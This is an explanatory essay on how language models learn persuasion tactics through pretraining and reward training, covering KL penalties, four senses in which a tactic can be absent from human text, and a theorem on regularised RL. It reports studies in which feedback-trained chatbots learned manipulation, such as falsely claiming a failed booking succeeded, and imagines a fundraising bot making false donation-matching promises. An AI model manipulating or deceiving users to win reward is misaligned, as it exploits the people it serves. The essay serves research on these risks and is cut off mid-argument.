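# Ways a Persuasion Tactic Can Be Absent from a Language Model's Pretraining Distribution

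## How language models learn to persuade, from pretraining to feedback

A large language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time, using statistical patterns from a huge amount of human writing. Some of that writing is meant to persuade, such as advertisements, sermons, campaign speeches and begging letters. Chatbots built on these models can persuade people too. A common view holds that a model trained to imitate human text can use only the persuasion tactics found in that text, and that later training on people's reactions could teach it others. Judging this view requires a rough understanding of how both kinds of training work.

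*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasive language models, defines persuasion as influence that works through a person's thinking and decisions and that the person could in principle resist. This includes both open argument and manipulation, which covertly exploits weak points in someone's decision-making. According to the review, a model's output may persuade because the pretraining data contained examples of persuasion, because later training directly rewarded it, or because the model is prompted to persuade someone, for instance to give money to charity.

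Charity fundraising is a convenient example throughout, because researchers have studied it with both human and artificial persuaders. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired up online workers and asked one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay to Save the Children. They collected 1,017 conversations and labelled ten strategies in a subset of 300. These included appeals to emotion, a small request made to prepare for a larger one ("foot-in-the-door"), and the persuader's own promise to give ("self-modeling"). In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People who talked with it donated about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus, on average, than people who talked with professional canvassers. That chatbot got its strategy from a prompt, and nobody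 had trained it on donations. Suppose a charity builds a similar chatbot and then trains it, using donations as feedback.

### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In a step called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the procedure.

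The model acquires these probabilities during pretraining, the long first stage of training. At each position in a human-written document, the training algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token the writer used, then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make that token more probable. The error at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real token, so the error is largest when the model confidently predicts a different token.

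The probability of a whole message follows from the token probabilities by multiplication, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

P(message) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × …

One of Wang and colleagues' sample sentences for self-modeling is "I will match your donation." Suppose each word is a token and the full stop is the token that ends the message. If the model, at this point in a conversation, gives the six tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.02, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.0001. Each further token multiplies that probability by at most one, so even a dull paragraph is very improbable as an exact string. The offer itself can still be common, because the chatbot could word it in many other ways.

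### The pretraining distribution, the base model and the starting model

Discussions of what a model "got from its training data" often run together three different probability distributions over text.

The pretraining distribution is the source of human-written text from which developers drew the model's data. It gives every possible text a probability, possibly zero, but nobody can look those probabilities up because developers have only a finite sample. The distribution reflects the writing of many people rather than any one person. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) stress that a language model learns to mimic a group of people, each with their own abilities and biases, and they write the target of imitation as a weighted blend. In any given context, each writer's weight is proportional to the chance that the text so far came from that writer. After the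 words "Dear supporter", professional fundraisers get most of the weight. In the middle of a crime novel, a line about a needy orphan may reflect the novelist's idea of a swindler more than the way fundraisers write.

The base model is the model after pretraining, before any further training. It approximates the pretraining distribution, but it has limited size and learned from a limited sample, so the probability it gives a particular text can differ from that text's probability in the distribution. It may give some probability to a sentence no person would write, or too much or too little to a real one. It also behaves unlike a chatbot. Lambert shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing a phrase about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the name, then continues with loosely related facts and scraps of what look like web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further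 training, answers in two sentences.

Feedback training usually starts from a model that has already been fine-tuned, rather than from the base model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established the usual order of work at OpenAI. Paid labellers wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, then collected rankings of the model's outputs and trained on those. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, likewise started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction tuning and safety training.

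A tactic that appears during feedback training can be new relative to the starting model but old relative to the pretraining distribution. Guilt-tripping, for example, is common in human letters and novels, yet a chatbot fresh from safety training may hardly ever do it. Published labels do not always show whether a starting model has only been pretrained. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) use "Base" in one comparison for open models that they had already tuned for dialogue, and in others for commercial models exactly as their developers supplied them. The label means that a model had no special training for persuasion, which is all those comparisons required, and not that it had only been pretrained.

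### Training on feedback

Reinforcement learning (RL) improves a model by trial and scoring. For the fundraising chatbot, one round might go as follows.

1. **Sample.** A user writes that they have never heard of the charity. The chatbot generates several candidate replies by ordinary sampling.
2. **Score.** Each reply receives a number, the reward. Here it could be the amount that the user goes on to give.
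3. **Update.** The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

The updated model then produces the next batch of samples. RL differs from pretraining mainly in that nobody has to write an example answer. The model generates the replies itself and the score applies to each whole reply, whereas in pretraining the right token is whatever the human writer put.

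Real donations are hard to use as a reward because each user gives at most once, at the end, and recruiting users costs money. Developers therefore often train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score a reply would earn. Ouyang and colleagues used their rankings to train one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million examples from Meta's chatbot to predict whether a user will give a reply a "Love" reaction. Its developers used it alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In their work on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicts, at each turn, how far a reply will shift the listener's opinion.

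A reward model can also steer a chatbot without any RL. In best-of-n, the software generates n candidate replies, scores them with the reward model and sends the highest-scoring one. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with at least 12 candidates per turn. Lambert points out that best-of-n doesn't change the underlying model. A user of the charity's chatbot would see more persuasive messages, but the model would be no more likely to generate them on each draw.

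Hard training against a reward model tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only a stand-in for what the developers want. The score keeps rising while the replies get worse, sometimes to the point of nonsense. The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving away from a fixed reference, with the distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P and an old distribution Q, it is

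KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x, and the natural logarithm gives an answer in units called nats. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The measure is not symmetrical, and the version common in RL charges most heavily when the new model often produces something that the reference model rarely would.

Suppose that the starting model's replies come in two kinds: 90% give facts about the charity and 10% appeal to guilt. Training changes the split to half and half and leaves the wording within each kind alone. The divergence is then

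0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

Suppose a factual reply brings in 30 pence on average and a guilt-laden one 50 pence. The new split raises the average from 32 to 40 pence, a gain of 8. If the developers set the penalty rate at 10 pence per nat, the penalty for the change is about 5 pence, so the change is worth making. At 20 pence per nat the penalty is about 10 pence, which exceeds the gain, although a smaller change would still be worth making. Lambert derives the best compromise for the general case, which is to multiply each output's old probability by e raised to the power of its reward divided by the penalty rate, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With this formula, guilt-laden replies make up about 45% of the total under the lower penalty rate and 23% under the higher.

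According to Lambert, the reference model in this calculation is most often the instruction-tuned model, or sometimes a checkpoint from earlier RL. The penalty therefore keeps the chatbot close to the model it was when feedback training began, and close to human writing only to the extent that the starting model was.

### When the feedback comes from the person being persuaded

Suppose reinforcement learning (RL) rewards a chatbot for the donations it raises. One reply might truthfully tell a user what 50 pence buys, and another might say "I will match your donation." Human persuaders in Wang and colleagues' experiment could keep that promise, and 42% of them did donate something. A chatbot has no money to give, so its promise would be false. If the false promise raises more than the truthful reply, RL makes it more probable, because the algorithm only compares scores and a reply can score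 well by either helping or manipulating the user.

Williams and colleagues argue that this follows from optimising any reward that people supply, and they demonstrate it with simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot tries to book a ticket but the booking tool fails, which the user cannot see. The simulated users gave bad ratings when the chatbot reported the error, and during training it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Simulated ratings cannot establish how often real users would reward such a claim, but the mechanism requires only that some of them do.

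Tasks with checkable answers show how much depends on the feedback. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares training on an imperfect reward with training on a perfect one, given only for correct answers to questions or for programs that passed every test. Under the perfect reward, correctness went up while approval from human evaluators rose slightly or fell, and the evaluators' mistaken approvals grew much less than under the imperfect reward. Fundraising has no correct answer to check against. The charity wants the donation, and the donation is itself the effect of the influence, so replacing a noisy reward with an exact count of the money raised would not separate honest appeals from dishonest ones.

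### The imitation-bounds argument

Pretraining improves a model only at matching human text, so the imitation-bounds argument holds that a model can learn from it only those ways of influencing people that people have already put into writing. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) states a broader expectation of this kind, that a model trained on human data would not outperform the humans who produced it, and then turns to cases where one does. Feedback training scores a reply by its effect, whether or not it resembles anything a person wrote. On this argument, it could therefore reach tactics that are absent from the pretraining distribution, and Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that RL would discover "novel shortcuts" to persuasion. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) draws a matching contrast for manipulation, which may come from imitating examples in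 novels and other internet text, or from an incentive to win human approval by whatever means work.

A tactic that a search fails to find in the pretraining data may be absent in one of several senses, or not absent at all. Suppose that after some weeks of feedback training, the charity's staff notice a habit in the chatbot. When a user mentions having children, it asks what they had for breakfast, requests the price of that breakfast as a gift, and doubles the request once the user agrees. The staff search the pretraining data and find no such exchange. They may conclude that the tactic had zero probability in human writing, or that it was possible but too rare to appear in any feasible number of samples. Someone who knows Wang and colleagues' conversations might object that "Do you have kids?" and the small first request are both old moves, and that only the combination is new. A veteran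 canvasser might say that even the combination is old, and that the chatbot has only begun to reserve it for parents. The failed search is compatible with all four accounts, which differ in how much feedback training would have had to add.

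## What counts as one tactic, and four ways it can be missing

We have to decide how specifically to describe a tactic before we can say whether human text lacks it. The charity's staff would have found many examples if they had searched instead for fundraisers who ask for a little and then for more. They would have found no matches for the chatbot's exact words, but that is true of almost any message longer than a few sentences.

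### A tactic as a set of texts

It helps to treat a tactic as a set: all the texts that carry it out, in any wording. Foot-in-the-door is then the set of all conversations in which the persuader wins agreement to a small gift and follows it with a larger request. The tactic's probability is the sum of the probabilities of those texts:

P(T) = Σ P(x), over every text x in T

Adding detail to a description can only remove texts from the set it covers, so a detailed description never has a higher probability than the looser one it refines. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, give an idea of how fast the numbers fall. They used language models to label all 10,600 persuader turns in PersuasionForGood, Wang and colleagues' corpus of conversations, with 41 strategies grouped into 11 categories. The main labelling model put 389 turns (3.7%) in the "Commitment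 / Consistency" category, including 45 (0.4%) under foot-in-the-door, one of its four strategies. Foot-in-the-door turns that first ask for the price of a breakfast would be rarer still, and perhaps absent.

If tactics are defined by broad headings such as "flattery" and "appeal to authority", almost every tactic fits under at least one of them. If a tactic is defined by its exact wording, a 200-token message has a probability of about 1 in 10^60, even if each token has a probability of one half. Someone could therefore use the same chatbot reply to argue that RL invents tactics, by quoting its exact wording, or that it doesn't, by calling the reply foot-in-the-door.

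One reasonable way to choose a level of description is to include only the details that change the outcome. If the chatbot raises just as much money by asking about lunch instead of breakfast, the tactic is a small request tied to a meal. If donations fall, the description should mention breakfast. The charity could find out by experiment, though testing every detail of every reply would soon get expensive.

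A tactic can also be common in one setting and rare in another, so anyone who claims it is absent has to specify the distribution and the kind of conversation.

### What the catalogues leave out

Researchers usually choose a level of description by adopting a list of strategies, and these lists vary widely in length. According to the website Changing Minds, Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole identified more than 820 persuasive strategies in the academic literature in 1994 and cut them to 64, whereas Robert Cialdini's list has six principles. *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020), which describes a donation chatbot built on Wang and colleagues' ten strategies, mentions another scheme with 28. Much of this variation probably comes from how finely each author divides the same behaviour.

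Wang and colleagues drew their ten strategies from theories of persuasion and a first reading of ten conversations. Seven are appeals and three are kinds of question, such as asking whether the other person has heard of the charity. Of the 4,313 sentences they counted, 1,737, or 40%, are labeled "non-strategy". These include greetings and thanks, but also every direct request for money, including requests to give more. Wang and colleagues left requests out because every conversation contains them, whether or not it ends in a donation. Leaving them out is sensible for predicting donations, but it would hide part of the breakfast tactic. A coder would probably label "Do you have kids?" a personal question, mark the breakfast question and the doubled request as non-strategy, and notice nothing odd. The researchers had also given the persuaders tips on strategies, with example sentences, so the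 counts partly reflect those suggestions.

A longer list of strategies doesn't necessarily reveal more. Wang and colleagues' coders found foot-in-the-door 134 times in 300 conversations, while the main model used by Petrova and colleagues found it in only 45 turns across all 1,017 conversations. The methods differ, since the coders labelled each sentence and the model gave each turn a single label. But the boundaries between strategies are also unstable, because the three labelling models chose the same strategy for only 34% of turns. One model labelled guilt induction in 104 conversations, the others in 35 and 36, and all three agreed on just 16.

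Five of the 41 strategies, including "Promise", received no turns. Yet the persuaders did make promises, such as the offer to match a donation, which Wang and colleagues count as self-modeling and Petrova and colleagues count as reciprocity. A count of zero may only mean that the cases were filed under a similar label.

The choice of catalogue matters more when RL trains a system to choose from it. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) trained a fundraising system whose learned part picks one of 27 labels. They call these persuasive strategies, although their sample dialogue includes "greeting", "thank" and "praise-user". The software then looks for a suitable sentence among those that human persuaders wrote in PersuasionForGood. A language model writes the reply only if no sentence matches closely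 enough.

This design suits the researchers' aim of fitting strategies to personalities. The system can learn to reorder the 27 labels or reserve some for certain users, but it cannot learn a 28th. If the backup language model produced a new strategy, the record would still show the label the system had picked. A record with no new strategies would therefore not be evidence about what RL can discover.

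In their political study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a catalogue to instruct models instead of labelling what they wrote. They gave the model in each conversation one of eight prompts. Six prompts describe an approach:

- presenting facts and evidence
- drawing out the user's views before arguing ("deep canvassing")
- telling stories
- pointing out that other people agree
- appealing to the user's own moral values
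- using a mixture of devices taken from debates in the UK Parliament

A seventh prompt describes all six and lets the model choose, and the eighth only tells it to be as persuasive as possible. Under those two prompts especially, a model might do something that no one has listed. Comparing the prompts would then show a change in opinion without identifying its cause.

In their work with canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the people being persuaded to rate their conversation partner on 14 items. The items covered seven mechanisms fixed in advance, such as anticipated regret and escalating commitment, so a donor moved by something else would have had no item for reporting it.

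### The four senses, defined

Even with the tactic, the distribution and the setting fixed, "absent" can mean four things. Below, P is the named distribution, such as the pretraining distribution for fundraising conversations.

A **zero-probability tactic** has P(T) = 0. Because P(T) is a sum of nonnegative probabilities, it is zero only if every text that carries out the tactic has probability zero under P. For the fundraising chatbot, a candidate would be a string of meaningless characters that somehow makes readers generous, provided that no person would ever write a string of that kind.

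A **rare tactic** has a positive probability P(T), but its expected number of appearances in N samples, N × P(T), is below one. Suppose one fundraising reply in ten million is a poem in which the user's childhood toy asks for the money. A training run that samples 100,000 replies has about a 1% chance of producing such a poem. A run that samples a billion should produce about a hundred, so the tactic isn't rare for that run.

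A **recombined tactic** joins familiar moves in an unfamiliar way. The definition needs a threshold for "familiar", such as appearing in 1% of fundraising conversations. Each move must be above the threshold and the combination below it. If order matters, only conversations that use the moves in that order count towards the combination. The chatbot's breakfast routine would qualify if personal questions, small first requests and follow-up requests were each familiar but the sequence was not. The definition also needs a minimum size for a move. If single words counted as moves, almost everything would be recombined, because nearly every new sentence is a combination of familiar words.

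A **retargeted tactic** is familiar in itself, but the persuader now uses it selectively, on a cue that did not previously trigger it. Suppose that the chatbot at first makes a small opening request to 10% of users, whether or not they mention children. After training, it makes the request to 42% of the users who mention children and 2% of the others. If one user in five mentions children, the overall rate is still 10%, because

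0.2 × 42% + 0.8 × 2% = 8.4% + 1.6% = 10%.

The tactic's overall probability has not changed, but its probability given the cue has quadrupled. One conversation cannot show this, because a small request to a parent looks the same before and after training. Counting how often each strategy appears would not show it either, unless the count also included something about the users.

### How the senses overlap

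The terms "zero-probability" and "rare" describe how probable a tactic is, and no tactic can be both under the same distribution. "Recombined" describes what a tactic is made of, and "retargeted" describes who receives it. A tactic can therefore fit several descriptions at once. The breakfast routine might be rare, recombined and retargeted, so one person can call it rare and another can call it a new mixture of old moves without disagreeing.

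Recombined tactics are usually also rare. If three moves occur independently in 10%, 5% and 2% of conversations, all three occur together in 0.01%. If the six possible orders are equally likely, any one order occurs in about 1 conversation in 60,000, and each additional move lowers the figure further. Real moves are not independent, since some go together and others clash, but the number of possible combinations still grows very quickly. Petrova and colleagues' 41 strategies can form 101,270 different sets of four. With four or five strategies in a typical conversation, their corpus of 1,017 conversations is too small to contain more than a small fraction of those sets, even ignoring order.

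However, a recombined tactic can be an unfamiliar combination by the 1% threshold and still be common enough that a large training run would sample it without any special help. For example, a sequence that occurs once in 60,000 conversations should turn up about 17 times in a million.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, drew a related distinction among three kinds of creativity. In her definitions, quoted in *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity moves through an existing space of possibilities and may reach places that nobody has visited. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules that define the space. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives a famous move by AlphaGo, a program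 that plays the board game Go, as an example of exploratory creativity because the move was new but followed the rules. Its examples of transformational creativity include the invention of non-Euclidean geometry.

Of Boden's three kinds of creativity, combinational creativity corresponds closely to recombined tactics, and an exploratory discovery resembles a rare tactic, which the distribution allows but people seldom or never produce. A transformational idea can still have a nonzero probability. For example, a fundraising letter that urges people to keep their money breaks the basic rule of fundraising letters, but somebody could easily write one as a joke or as reverse psychology. Retargeting matches none of the three kinds, because Boden classified ideas, not the choice of whom to use them on.

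Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023), in *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*, apply the typology to language models. They also use Boden's distinction between an idea that is new to its producer and one that is new in human history, which resembles the difference between a tactic new to the starting model and one new to human writing. They argue that models trained to follow a given distribution can achieve at most combinational or exploratory creativity. Other kinds of training might in theory let a model abandon the rules it has learned, but in their view the feedback training used at the time tended to make text less diverse and more banal.

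This is closely related to the imitation-bounds argument, and Franceschelli and Musolesi reach it mainly by reasoning from how models are trained, not by testing what they produce. They also use a different standard, asking whether an output is surprising as well as new and valuable, whereas a tactic that raises donations may be unsurprising.

*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) questions whether the typology suits AI at all. Boden designed it around human creators, who rarely transform a field and only with great effort, while AI systems produce large volumes of work quickly. The four senses of absence avoid part of this objection, because the probability of a text doesn't depend on whether its author counts as creative, but speed and volume still pose a problem for them.

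### Three hard cases

Some tactics appear in print mainly as descriptions. A psychology paper that explains how to confuse a donor into giving does not carry out the tactic unless it prints a sample script. Descriptions of a tactic can therefore be fairly common while texts that carry it out are rare or have probability zero. "Confusion Induction" is another of the five strategies that Petrova and colleagues' main model never assigned, but its count of zero is weak evidence of absence. If turns were independent, a tactic used on average three times in 10,600 turns would still have about a 5% chance of not appearing.

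Descriptions also affect what a model does when someone includes them in a prompt, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their eight. A model that almost never uses a tactic in ordinary conversations might use it often in conversations that begin with an explanation of it. The charity could then obtain the tactic without any RL.

Other tactics occur in dialogue without having a name. In a sample conversation from Wang and colleagues, the person being persuaded offers to match the persuader's gift. The persuader answers that if the other person gives the full 30 cents, "i will have no moral right to donate less". This reply is labeled self-modeling, which Wang and colleagues define as first declaring an intention to give and then acting as a role model. But this persuader makes one gift depend on the other, so the listener becomes responsible for both. None of the ten strategies describes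 that. The tactic is still present in human text, and naming it would not change its probability. The lack of a name only makes it harder to search for and to request in a prompt.

The last case is a tactic that works through speed or volume. A chatbot could answer every doubt within seconds with a dozen relevant facts, in ten thousand conversations at once. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders because it can produce large quantities of information almost instantly. The number of facts in a conversation is a feature of the text, so an unusually dense conversation can be a rare tactic in the sense defined above. But the same words can arrive after two seconds or a week, so the delay before a reply is not a feature of the text.

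*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) explains that research on persuasion has long separated the source, the message, the channel and the receiver. Replying quickly and holding thousands of conversations at once are matters of delivery, which a probability distribution over messages doesn't cover, so none of the four senses of absence applies to them. A chatbot could outperform every human fundraiser through speed and scale while sending only sentences that human fundraisers had already written.

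## Zero probability, in human writing and in the model

Some tactics may well have a probability of exactly zero in human writing, but almost none do in a language model, because of how it turns its calculations into probabilities.

### Why a model gives every text some probability

At each position in a text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

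P(token) = e^(score of that token) / Σ e^(score), summed over all tokens

Since e raised to any finite power is positive, every token gets a positive probability. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with scores of 5, 2 and −10. Their probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 0.00003%. The last token is very unlikely, but the software could still draw it.

The probability of a whole message is a product of such numbers, so it is positive too. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about models that solve mathematics problems, which give some probability to every finite answer that the rules of generation permit. Likewise, the fundraising chatbot gives a positive probability to a string of meaningless characters that makes readers generous, even if no person would write it, and to every guilt trip that safety training has discouraged.

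Pretraining also discourages probabilities very close to zero. The error at each position grows without limit as the probability given to the real token approaches zero. Nobody can list exactly which words people would never use in a given place, so a model avoids enormous errors by giving every token a little probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes a language model as a blend of the true distribution of human text, which gets most of the weight, and a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, which gets a small share.

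They call this picture idealised, but they illustrate it with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. When they blended that model with a uniform distribution, its text turned to nonsense as soon as it included a word that had never followed the previous four. From then on, the model had to continue a sequence for which it had no examples.

### Where exact zeros come from

Developers often change the probabilities before drawing a token. In top-k sampling, the software keeps the k most probable tokens and sets the probabilities of the rest to zero. In top-p sampling, it keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods make text more coherent by removing unlikely tokens.

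Suppose that, after the words "I will", the chatbot gives "donate" a probability of 50%, "give" 30%, "match" 15% and everything else 5%. Top-p sampling with p set to 0.7 keeps only "donate" and "give", so the sentence "I will match your donation" is now impossible. But the chatbot can still use the tactic if it can write "I will give the same as you". Truncation gives a tactic zero probability only when it blocks every wording of it.

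Truncation can also remove things that people write. Hewitt and colleagues point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name". Top-p sampling at 0.95 therefore excludes "was", although plenty of people have written "My name was". Truncation can likewise keep a tactic that people use in writing out of a chatbot's output.

If developers truncate during RL, the training algorithm never scores a reply that contains an excluded token. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) gives the example of ROLL, a training framework that samples with top-p at 0.7 and top-k at 50. Truncation can cause a mismatch in which the software draws replies from one distribution while the update assumes another. Of 55 entries in the accompanying survey that disclosed their sampling settings, seven trained with such a mismatch and did not correct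 it. That count leaves out developers who truncate and correct for the mismatch, so it doesn't show how many truncate.

*Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two corrections for the mismatch. Developers can exclude the same tokens in the update as in the sampling, which removes the mismatch but leaves those tokens at zero probability. Alternatively, they can switch truncation off, which removes both the mismatch and the zeros.

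Even a zero probability caused by truncation may not be permanent. The software recomputes which tokens to exclude from the model's current scores, and each update to the model's parameters can change scores in many contexts. If donors respond well to "I can match your gift", training on that sentence may also raise the score of "match" after "I will". The word could then return to the permitted set there, even though it was never rewarded in that position.

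The other source of exact zeros is rounding. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a training run in which 16.5% of the recorded tokens had a probability of exactly one, both in the software that generated the text and in the software that updated the model. An exact softmax over a large vocabulary can never give a token a probability of one, but here the other tokens' combined probability was too small to register in the arithmetic. Such zeros hardly matter for persuasion, because a tactic that depended on those other tokens would almost never have appeared anyway.

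### What a KL penalty does to a zero

Lambert's formula for the best compromise between reward and KL penalty determines what happens to a tactic whose starting probability is zero.

Let old(y|x) be the starting model's probability of reply y in conversation x, let R(y) be the reward for that reply, and let β be the penalty rate. The aim is to find the new probabilities that maximise

Σ new(y|x) × R(y) − β × Σ new(y|x) × ln( new(y|x) / old(y|x) )

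while adding up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation. For replies with a positive old probability, it runs as follows.

1. Add a term λ × (Σ new(y|x) − 1), where λ is a constant that will make the probabilities add up to one.
2. At the maximum, a small change in any reply's probability brings no further gain. Differentiating with respect to new(y|x) therefore gives R(y) − β × [ ln( new(y|x) / old(y|x) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0.
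3. Rearrange this to ln new(y|x) = ln old(y|x) + R(y)/β + c, where c is the same for every reply.
4. Raise e to the power of both sides:

new(y|x) = old(y|x) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is much older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived versions of it in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

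A reply with an old probability of zero needs separate treatment, because the logarithm in step 2 would divide by zero. If the new model gave such a reply any probability, the KL divergence would be infinite, and no finite reward could make up for that penalty, so the best new probability is zero. A reply with a positive old probability keeps a positive probability, because the old probability is multiplied by a positive factor. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this for starting models that give every option some probability. So, if rewards are finite, the best compromise makes exactly the same replies possible as the starting model did.

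### From "zero" to "very small"

Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) use this property in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* to argue that RL from human feedback "does not fundamentally extend a base model's capabilities". They count a model as able to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a non-zero probability. They say this training only reweights the base model's outputs, so an answer that starts with zero probability still has zero probability at the end. They use this argument to explain earlier experiments in which models trained with RL mostly kept to reasoning that the base model could already produce.

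The mathematics is right, but the zero-probability condition almost never applies, because under a softmax every model gives every correct answer some probability. By Lv and colleagues' definition, even an untrained model with random parameters has the capacity to prove any theorem whose proof fits within its output limit. RL cannot extend this capacity, since every model already has it in full. To explain the experiments, Lv and colleagues would need an argument about answers with very small probabilities, for which the formula behaves quite differently.

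Suppose that a fundraising tactic has a starting probability p and raises more than every alternative by at least some fixed amount. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the reweighting formula to whole strategies and works out how large this advantage must be, relative to β, for one strategy to take over. For the tactic to make up at least half of all replies, an advantage of β × ln( (1 − p) / p ) is enough. At a penalty rate of 10 pence per nat, this comes to:

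| Starting probability of the tactic | Advantage needed to reach half of all replies |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22 pence |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92 pence |
| 1 in 10 million | £1.61 |
| 1 in 10^60 | £13.82 |
| exactly zero | no amount is enough |

The advantage needed rises only with the logarithm of the rarity. A tactic that is a thousand times rarer needs about 69 pence more, so a strong enough reward can make a rare tactic common. The table also shows that a tactic with positive probability can still be too rare for the available reward to make it common. Donors with a £1 bonus, like those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, can give at most 100 pence. At 10 pence per nat, the odds of a tactic can then grow at most e^10 times, or about 22,000 times. A tactic that started at 1 in 10 million would reach about 1 in 450.

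Some developers reset the reference model during training, as in the ProRL models that Wu and colleagues study. After a reset, the penalty measures distance from the partly trained model. If the charity reset once and the tactic kept its full £1 advantage, a second round would multiply the odds by 22,000 again and bring the tactic to about 98% of replies. A tactic with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero after any number of resets.

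A tactic becomes more likely only relative to replies that earn a lower reward. Wu and colleagues show that when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the proportions among correct answers don't change. Likewise, if a novel appeal starts out a thousand times rarer than a familiar one and both raise 50 pence, it will still be a thousand times rarer under the best compromise.

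A model can put 99.9% of its probability on one option without any other option's probability reaching zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* infers from its theorem that a model trained with a KL penalty cannot collapse onto a few outputs, since every option keeps a non-zero probability. Non-zero probabilities do not rule out near-collapse, which *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* derives from the same formula.

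The formula also describes the best distribution in principle, but a real neural network may be unable to represent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the network can't represent it and the penalty rate is low, training tends to concentrate probability on a few successful outputs. A charity that relied on the formula might expect a range of successful appeals and get the same one repeatedly. Training also can't favour a reply directly until the software has sampled it at least once, which may never happen if the tactic is rare enough.

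### Tactics that nobody has used

In human writing, a tactic can have a probability of exactly zero. Presumably, no professional fundraiser has ever sent a blank reply to a donor who says she has just lost her job, and then sent blank replies to each of her next ten messages. No search of the training data could prove this, but it is reasonable to suppose that there are things people would not do in a given situation.

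Some situations are themselves new. Before the 2020s, probably few fundraisers had dealt with a donor whose AI assistant reads the messages first and advises on each reply. If the pretraining data contain no such conversations, they give no direct evidence of what fundraisers would say in one, but the model must still assign a probability to every possible message.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study the risk that this creates. They consider developers who train a model to imitate people they trust to avoid certain bad outcomes, and then use RL with a KL penalty that keeps the result close to the imitation. Cohen and colleagues ask whether the penalty stops the trained model from doing things the trusted people would never do.

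The imitator is Bayesian, meaning it combines many weighted hypotheses about how people behave. After each observed action, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that action, then rescales the weights. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

Two hypotheses about fundraisers can make identical predictions in data without AI assistants. One is that fundraisers always answer politely. The other is that they answer politely until an AI assistant joins the conversation, then send only blank messages. No amount of data without assistants changes the hypotheses' relative weight. If the strange hypothesis starts with one thousandth of the total weight and the polite one with the rest, it still has one thousandth when the first assistant appears. The imitator then gives blank messages a probability of at least 1 in 1,000,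 although no fundraiser would send them. If blank messages earned a high reward, RL could make them the chatbot's regular reply with a KL divergence from the imitator of about ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats.

### The theorem, step by step

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an ideal imitator called Solomonoff induction. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could produce predictions. Each program's initial weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The method can't be run in practice, but theorists use it as a model of a very careful and open-minded predictor.

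Their Theorem 1 states that when an event E happens for the first time, there is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns close to the highest achievable reward yet has a limited KL divergence from the imitator, and the proof constructs such a policy.

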